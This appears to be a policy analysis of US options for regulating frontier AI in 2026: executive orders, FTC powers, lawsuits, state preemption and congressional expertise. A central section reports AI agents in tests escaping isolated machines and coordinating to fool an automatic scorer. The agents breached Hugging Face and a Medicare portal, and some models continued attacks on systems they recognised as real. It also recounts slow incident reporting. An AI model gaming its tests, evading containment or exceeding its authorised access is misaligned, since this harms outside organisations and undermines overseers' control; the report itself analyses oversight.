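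Meyer and Sitaraman put gridlock in Congress first among the causes of the trend. For people who oppose a new agency because a president might abuse it, the alternative is therefore an arrangement in which the president already has considerable power over AI companies and few procedures to follow.

### The White House Accord

Trump's other main initiative is much less demanding for the companies. On September 29, 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The companies should also make sure their models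 don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

On paper, the accord overlaps a good deal with what the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, but it is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

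The accord provides for no common auditor or method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. A company that dislikes one auditor's conclusions could presumably hire another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

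Trump also mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head what he called a Super Intelligence Force. A president can create an office like this in a day and give it direct access to him, but he can't give it the power to fine companies or license models unless Congress has already granted that power to someone in the executive branch. The next president can also abolish the office just as quickly.

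### The Federal Trade Commission

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, so it may learn things the companies have not volunteered to anyone.

The FTC's main legal tool is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publishes a safety framework, uses it to help sell its products, and secretly ignores it, the FTC could treat that as deception. The accord might become slightly enforceable in the same way, since the companies signed it in public.

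A company that makes no promises is harder for the FTC to pursue. The FTC would have to show that releasing the model was unfair, meaning it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the benefits. That would be difficult to prove before a disaster happened. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FTC may also drop an investigation that the White House dislikes.

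### Lawsuits

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. In a negligence case, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. In a product liability case, they may only have to prove the product was defective, but courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to go ahead.

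Lawsuits over harm caused by AI already give developers a reason to be careful, and they don't require Congress to have AI expertise. They work best when the harm is limited and easy to trace. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can blame the criminal, the hospital's poor security or another company that modified the model. Businesses that lose money when a cyberattack shuts down their bank or power supply often can't recover it through a negligence claim, because most states restrict claims for purely financial losses.

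Lawsuits work much less well against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though the expected benefit to society would be fifty times the cost. Insurance would help only if someone required the developer to buy it and an insurer was willing to cover losses that large.

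It is also hard to get a court to act before harm occurs. Someone asking a court to forbid a dangerous act in advance must usually show that serious harm to them is likely and imminent. Outsiders can rarely show that about an unreleased model because most of the evidence is inside the company.

### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first major safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and commits the company to stronger precautions before it builds or releases such a model. The people who write these frameworks know more about the models than any regulator does, and they can revise a test within weeks of learning that it doesn't work.

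AI companies can quickly revise their safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. That may be sensible for one company, but if every company had the same option, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. This requirement is modest, and a federal law could override it.

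### Could a federal law leave less regulation than no law?

Congress can override state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, with no federal safety regime to take their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart, so the 99 included people who still wanted to override state laws. The moratorium also came with no federal safety rules, and many senators might accept preemption as part of a serious federal law. Republicans tried that November to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), but that attempt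 also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He said that AI companies needed a central source of approval (Hendrix, *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). The order provides for suing states whose AI laws go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national policy and for withholding federal money from them (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, 2025).

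An executive order can't cancel a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The Justice Department could argue that one state is in effect regulating the whole country, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs.

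There is still a good case for a single national rule. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government has classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that state officials generally can't see. Separate state rules also waste effort. After the same incident, a developer will soon have 15 days to report to California and 72 hours to report to New York, and it may face different audit rules in Illinois. Fifty sets of rules would be worse, especially if they conflicted.

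So far, the main state laws on frontier models are fairly similar, and they put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Complying with three or four of them probably costs little compared with training a model. Many of the hundreds of other state AI bills deal with matters such as chatbots for children or automated hiring. Those bills may well burden smaller companies, but that is a poor reason to cancel rules about catastrophic risk.

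Whether a preemptive federal law would improve on the state laws described above depends on what it removes and what it adds. If Congress blocked those laws and only asked companies to publish a safety policy, companies would no longer have to report incidents to any state, and the Illinois audits would end. Even a stronger law could leave a gap if it cancelled the state duties immediately but gave a federal office a year or more to write replacements. A strict federal deadline for incident reports would do little good if no office had the funding to review them.

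A preemption clause that overrode every state rule affecting AI developers might block lawsuits as well as regulations, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. Drafters often try to prevent this by exempting "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that don't single out AI, but judges would have to decide which laws qualify.

Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as Trahan reportedly wants to do. But developers would lose some of the simplicity they want from preemption. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Anthropic, whose draft includes preemption, has promised to rewrite parts of it after criticism.

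### What no existing authority can do

In the earlier example, a developer finds two weeks before release that its new model gives serious help with cyberattacks. With no federal statute, the company wouldn't have to give the model to any federal agency for testing. Trump's June 2 scheme is voluntary, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The test result would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's law, so the company might not have to tell the state about it until it published its report at release.

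If federal officials heard about the model anyway, they could send another export-control letter. The June letter stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep selling to Americans, including criminals. Nor would the letter stop a company from using the model internally if only American citizens and permanent residents worked on the project.

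The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off, as Anthropic did. But if a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them, neither the developer nor the government can get them back. Any effective decision to restrict such a model therefore has to come before release, and no existing federal official has clear authority to make that decision on safety grounds.

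Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute this to relying on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and they want a new expert agency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes more narrowly that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to keep issuing private, one-off directives. A company that received one would have no published standard to meet and no guaranteed hearing. If officials decided not to issue a directive, the public might never learn that they had considered it.

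## What harm has occurred without a federal law?

Between April and July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least five outside organisations. Neither company intended the breaches or has reported any injuries, and the damage they describe is modest. But most of the breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months, and no federal AI law required the companies to tell anyone.

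| Breach | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's models | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, from its own monitoring | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | June 18 | By August 12 | September 11, a day after OpenAI's email | September 24 |
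| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | July 23–24 | July 27, for the two Anthropic could reach | July 30 |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and it ran the tests on machines it meant to keep off the internet. The models were working as agents, which can take actions on a computer by themselves. On July 8, agents stuck on tasks that were probably impossible found a way onto the internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

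A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

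OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

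Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, while investigating an alert about its internal systems.

OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, security staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7.

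A security standard would have had the best chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI already had an automated system that read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but it hadn't applied the system to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. A standard that only required isolated test machines might have achieved much less, since OpenAI had tested the isolation and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

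Mandatory reporting could have helped if it had covered the warning signs. If a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act had started on July 5, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the breach. But the people leading OpenAI's response hadn't yet realized that the agents were cooperating, so the report would probably have described a security problem the company had fixed. A government office seems unlikely to have stopped the tests within three days on the basis of that report. Once OpenAI discovered its role, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, so a deadline would have changed little at that point.

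Pre-release testing would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model and the breach happened during a test. A law that required more such tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause more accidents. An emergency order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have sped up the clean-up a little, since OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25.

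This case also gives opponents of regulation an argument. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to a model whose weights anyone can download. A law that required stricter filters, with no exception for people defending their own systems, would make this problem worse.

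### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics website run by another agency, Services Australia. It read some internal program files and settings and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

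Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government about the breach. The company had documented it internally by August 12 but didn't report it until September 10. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent its report to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the report took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the breach, and an inquiry is examining why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

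This is the best case for mandatory reporting. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about August 15, nearly four weeks before it did. The deadline would not have helped during the previous eight weeks, when the company apparently didn't know about the breach.

Even then, a lot would depend on how the law defined an incident. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would cover loss of control more broadly, but the report would go to the US Commerce Department, which would have to pass the warning on to Australia.

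Legal deadlines don't guarantee prompt reports, either. Services Australia has to notify a national regulator of serious breaches of personal data. Auditors found that between 2018 and 2025 it reported 117 of 165 such breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took about a month to report the Medicare breach.

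The agent's task required the internet, so it could not be kept offline. Live monitoring might have stopped the agent, or at least let OpenAI discover the breach in June instead of August. The usual pre-release tests measure what a model can do, and wouldn't have made this internal research any safer.

An emergency order would also have been useless, since the intrusion was over long before any official knew of it. Australia had the same problem in 2022, after hackers stole customer data from the telecoms company Optus. Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, said the government's emergency cyber powers had been "absolutely no use" because they applied only while an attack was under way (iTnews' *Services Australia struggles to gauge exposure to Optus data breach*).

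### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic began looking for breaches of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The test machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular.

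The most serious breach involved a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional one. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four of these runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

In a second test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third test, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

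Anthropic describes these breaches as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion because it sells the models, but the facts mostly support it. The models used basic techniques, and they didn't need to escape because the internet connection was already open.

A security standard would very probably have prevented all three. Somebody needed to check whether the machines were online and watch the tests as they ran, and a regulator could easily find the expertise for both. The standard would have to cover contractors as well as developers.

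Reporting rules couldn't have applied to the breaches while nobody knew about them. Once Anthropic had identified all three, it contacted the victims within three days, which is about as fast as the FRONTIER Act would require a company to notify the government. Reporting might still have helped indirectly, but only if the regulator passed warnings on to other developers. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, such a warning might have led Anthropic to check its own tests weeks earlier.

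Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during testing. When only two companies had come forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern". There is now more evidence of a pattern. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of these cases may have been trivial, but nobody has a complete list.

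### How much the public knows

Most of what the public knows about these breaches comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI chose the dates and questions that the METR and Redwood researchers could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers couldn't run the main model themselves. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

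Some readers thought the investigation wasn't independent enough. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had excluded the earlier warning signs and the later attack on its own systems. One suggested that the law require investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

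An investigative power like that would not have prevented any of the 2026 breaches, but it could have helped show how often agents do this when nobody is looking for it, which matters for any later law. An agency that could investigate but not license anything would also avoid many of the harms critics expect from a new regulator.

### Harm that people fear

The damage in these cases was far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, partly because the agents were looking for test answers. A criminal who directed similar agents at a hospital would have a different aim. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, suggests it might be the last such warning.

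The breach may also have been unusual, because the agents had reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and far more time to work than ordinary customers can give them. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer in this test. The company ran that experiment itself and describes it as preliminary.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, is more capable. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale and one it had never given a model before. In the 2025 version of the scale, a model reached this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra designed to refuse advanced hacking requests.

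The rating is a judgement about what Astra could do without those refusals. It does not show that anyone has used the model to cause a disaster, or that the refusals will fail. But OpenAI chose the scale, rated the model and decided which safeguards were good enough, and no federal law required an independent review.

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. In the June 2026 safety report for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model might help experts with known weapons without helping them invent new ones. A regulator that drew the line at known weapons could reach a different decision from the same test results.

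A randomized laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt the danger from amateurs who use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who were given a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All could use the internet, but only some could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

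These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and its participants were beginners, not the well-resourced groups that worry Anthropic. The trial is good evidence against the claim that AI models from that period could turn any amateur into a capable virologist, but it provides little evidence about what an expert could do with Mythos 5.

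Pre-release testing and emergency orders would have done little about the 2026 breaches, but they would be much more useful against deliberate misuse of a released model. Outside testers could check whether determined users can get past a model's refusals. If criminals later found a way, a regulator could order the model taken offline. So the case for giving a regulator power over releases rests mostly on harm that has not happened yet. The breaches are better evidence for security standards and incident reports that cover internal use.

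Even a strong US law would have limits here. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar hacking abilities soon. An American regulator could not recall downloaded copies, and it would have little power over developers in other countries.

### Does voluntary restraint make a law unnecessary?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It also began requiring automated monitoring of tests and training in which its more capable models could use tools. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

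In late September, OpenAI announced another pause for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The companies did all of this without a federal AI statute requiring it, which is evidence against the idea that they will release anything they can sell. OpenAI says the August measures caused significant cost and delay. A new agency might have taken longer to understand the test results and act on them. If it had punished every disclosure, it could also have made companies less willing to search their records as Anthropic did.

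But the companies also decided how long each pause lasted and what counted as safe enough to restart. The September incident suggests that the August fixes were incomplete, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to check them before training resumed. A company that pauses also loses ground to competitors that carry on, and OpenAI's framework already allows it to relax safeguards in response to a less careful rival. A law could apply the same minimum standard to every large US developer, so that careful companies would lose less ground.

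These pauses don't show what companies would do without outside scrutiny, either. OpenAI paused after a public breach, while Congress was considering several bills and soon after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The closest thing to a test under quieter conditions came in early July, when OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The public didn't know about it, and the hacking tests were running again two days later.

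## Does Congress know enough to design an AI agency?

A law that could have prevented the 2026 breaches would have needed careful drafting, and some opponents of a new agency doubt that Congress understands AI well enough to write one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Few members of Congress understand how frontier AI works.
2. Designing a good AI agency takes that kind of understanding.
3. Mistakes in an agency's design last for years.
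4. So an agency that Congress created now would probably be a bad one.

If all of this is right, Congress has a serious reason to wait. The agency might still be better than no statute, because even a badly designed agency can do some good.

### Who makes the argument

Ted Cruz told a *Politico* event in June 2023 that "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area," according to Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing’ in AI regulation* (2023). The same year, he told Fox News that Congress lacked "even the barest modicum of understanding" and was therefore far more likely to do harm than good.

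Cruz had other reasons too. He favoured light regulation and feared that strict rules would let China take the lead. But he expected AI to need a regulatory framework over the coming decades, so he saw Congress's ignorance as a reason to wait. Three years later he is negotiating a frontier AI bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He may think Congress has learned enough, or he may prefer to help write the law rather than leave it to the incoming Democratic majority.

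Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the 2023 hearing with Altman, worried instead about an agency's resources. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them" (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). He thought government regulation had produced about five failures for every success. Whether an agency could hire the scientists it needs is a separate problem from whether Congress knows enough to design one. Blumenthal wasn't arguing for inaction, since he and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body four months later.

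In a 2023 article in The Hill, *A tale of two AI futures*, George Washington University law professor Aram Gavoor wrote that the senators at the hearing agreed that many members of Congress knew too little about AI, and that they hoped to solve this by delegating to an agency. But he warned that the executive branch experts they would be delegating to "simply do not exist right now". This is less true today, because CAISI's researchers have since tested frontier models.

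### How much do members and their staff know?

The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists the previous occupations of the 541 members of the outgoing Congress, including non-voting delegates. The members include ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists, a geologist, five former software company executives, a software engineer, a computer systems analyst and a video game developer. Together they make up at most about 4% of Congress, while 187 members have law degrees.

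Counting members by occupation misses some who have engineering training. In an earlier Congress, more members had engineering degrees than listed engineering as an occupation, according to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering publication. But very few members have computer science degrees. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described himself in 2023 as one of three, and the number was still three in November 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025).

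A technical degree is a crude measure of what a member knows about AI. A lawyer who has sat through three years of AI hearings may know more about language models than someone who studied engineering in the 1980s. The members who write the bills are also unusually knowledgeable about AI. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in his seventies, went back to university to study machine learning. Most of their colleagues mainly need to know whom to trust, as they do when they vote on aviation safety and most other technical subjects.

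Members of Congress and their staff have a harder time knowing whom to trust when they have no independent experts to ask. Kornberg and Kinsella (2023), in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, a report for the Brennan Center, cite a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff in which 81% called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The survey is ten years old and covered every kind of policy, so it is weak evidence of how well staff understand AI today.

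More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staff who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He sees a shortage of technical talent in both parties, but especially among Republicans.

AI companies are willing to fill the gap with their own briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million, although Meta and Google were lobbying about much more than AI.

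### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own technical advisers. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for congressional committees. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, after Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won the House and began shrinking the government. The new majority also cut House committee staff by about a third. Transformer puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025.

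What Congress lost is easy to exaggerate, since the office could only advise, and critics complained that its longer studies arrived too late to be useful. Delay would be a bigger problem with AI, because a study that took 18 months might describe models that hardly anyone still used. But such an office can work faster. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI for the German parliament six months after ChatGPT's launch.

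Congress has partly replaced the office. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing".

The claim that few legislators understand frontier AI is therefore about right for the average member, but some of the people drafting the bills do understand it. Congress also caused much of its own shortage of advice, and could reverse it.

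### Do mistakes last?

In June 2023, Lieu himself said lawmakers had to be careful because correcting a mistaken act of Congress takes another act, Nextgov reported.

In 2009, for example, Congress passed a law to digitise medical records but didn't address how hospitals would transfer them to one another. According to the Brennan Center report, this omission slowed digitisation despite about $30 billion in federal spending. Congress passed new provisions on sharing records in 2016.

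Outsiders can sometimes catch a mistake before it becomes law. In 2016 senators drafted a bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Privacy experts criticized the draft, and it never passed. AI bills get plenty of similar scrutiny, including from companies that would have to obey them.

A mistake lasts longest when it is in the statute. An agency might take a year to replace a bad safety test, but it can't change a definition that Congress wrote. Gavoor proposes making Congress renew the agency's authority regularly. That would force legislators to revisit the law, but it would also let opponents shut the agency down by blocking renewal.

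If Congress waits until it understands AI better, it may still fail to act, because the gridlock that makes a bad law hard to repeal can also block a good one. Congress held prominent hearings on social media in 2018, but when Kornberg and Kinsella wrote their report five years later, Congress had passed neither a data privacy law nor new rules for the platforms.

### Delegation as an answer to ignorance

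The main reply is that legislators create agencies because they lack expertise themselves. Lieu (2023), in *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, wrote that he and his staff had spent more than two years on one bill about police use of facial recognition. Congress could never do that for every use of AI. An agency could move faster, hire experts and reverse its own mistakes.

In *Rep. Ted Lieu on what he wants to see from Congress*, a POLITICO Tech podcast episode, Lieu argued that lawmakers don't need technical expertise to regulate AI. He compared the task to creating the Food and Drug Administration, saying legislators didn't need to know how a drug affects the body to set up an agency that checks.

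In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran worked out when it makes sense for Congress to delegate. Congress can write the details of a policy itself and risk getting them wrong, or it can leave them to an agency that knows more but may have different goals.

A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose Congress has an ideal level of strictness for an AI rule, and the harm from missing it equals the square of the error. If Congress has to guess and typically misses by 5 units, the expected harm is 25. An agency that knows Congress's ideal level but prefers rules 3 units stricter would cause a harm of 9, so Congress should delegate. But if the agency also has to guess, and typically misses its own target by 4 units, the expected harm is 9 + 16 = 25, and Congress gains nothing by delegating.

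Blumenthal's warning matters because the case for delegation depends on the agency knowing more than Congress does. It also depends on who runs the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran studied major laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress delegated more on complex subjects, but gave the executive branch less discretion when the other party held the presidency. In 2027 a Democratic Congress would be delegating a very complex subject to Trump appointees.

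A 2023 essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, questions whether an AI agency would have any special expertise. Technical staff can explain how a model works, but regulating AI in cars or in policing also takes knowledge of cars or policing, which existing agencies already have. An agency in charge of every use of AI would become "a shadow legislator". This is a good objection to a general AI agency but a much weaker one to an agency limited to frontier models, because the danger that a model will escape its developer's control isn't specific to any one industry.

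Other critics object to delegation on principle. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance concedes in Townhall's *Schumer’s Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* that technology policy often requires expertise Congress doesn't have. He still doesn't want unelected officials making sweeping rules for AI developers. Anyone who holds both views has to accept that some technical questions will have no federal rule, or a poorly informed one.

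### What Congress can't delegate

Even if Congress delegates broadly, it has to make some decisions itself. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, told the 2023 hearing that Congress couldn't possibly keep up with technology and therefore needed an agency, but he added that the agency's scope "has to be defined by us".

The hearing also showed how difficult that would be. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define which companies the law should cover. Altman suggested a computing threshold because it was easiest, though he preferred one based on abilities. When Ossoff asked which abilities should count, even Altman, who runs an AI company, had no definition ready and wanted to send a more thoughtful answer later. Pressed again, he named manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents.

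Congress would have to choose the agency's mandate, what triggers its powers, its funding, and how courts or legislators could review its decisions. The mandate is mostly a political choice about which harms matter enough to regulate. Review is mostly a legal question, and Congress has many lawyers who can work on it. To set funding, Congress would need a rough idea of what AI researchers earn and how much computing the agency's tests would use.

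Defining the triggers requires the most technical knowledge. If Congress wrote "loss of control" into a law without defining it, the agency might have to investigate every chatbot that ignored an instruction. If Congress defined the term too narrowly, as California did, the agency might have no authority over something like the Medicare breach.

Vague drafting has also been riskier since *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies. Shortly before that decision, Kornberg and Kinsella argued that Congress would have to legislate more often and in greater detail as courts limited what agencies could do, and that it lacked the support to do so.

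Congress lacks some knowledge that nobody else has either. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that traditional regulation can't contain AI's risks because the companies themselves can't predict or explain everything their models do. That is a problem for any regulator, however expert. It is also a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, since some of what people believe about these models in 2027 will probably turn out to be wrong.

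Congress needs to know much less than the agency would, but Lieu's claim that lawmakers don't need technical expertise goes too far. At least some members, or staff they trust, have to understand the triggers.

### When a bad design is deliberate

The political scientist Terry Moe doubts that ignorance is the main problem. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that American politicians don't design agencies to be effective. A bill's supporters usually need votes from people who dislike it. Even when those people can't stop the agency, they can demand slow procedures, divided authority or extra opportunities for companies to sue, details that most voters never notice.

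Supporters make things worse by trying to protect the agency from future opponents. They know the other party may control it after the next election, so they write rigid rules and deadlines into the statute. These bind the agency's own experts, even when the rules clearly no longer work.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained some of the same features more favourably in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). They argued that Congress uses procedure to steer agencies it can't watch all the time. If an agency has to publish its plans in advance, affected groups can complain to Congress before the plans take effect. Congress can also favour one side by deciding who has to prove what.

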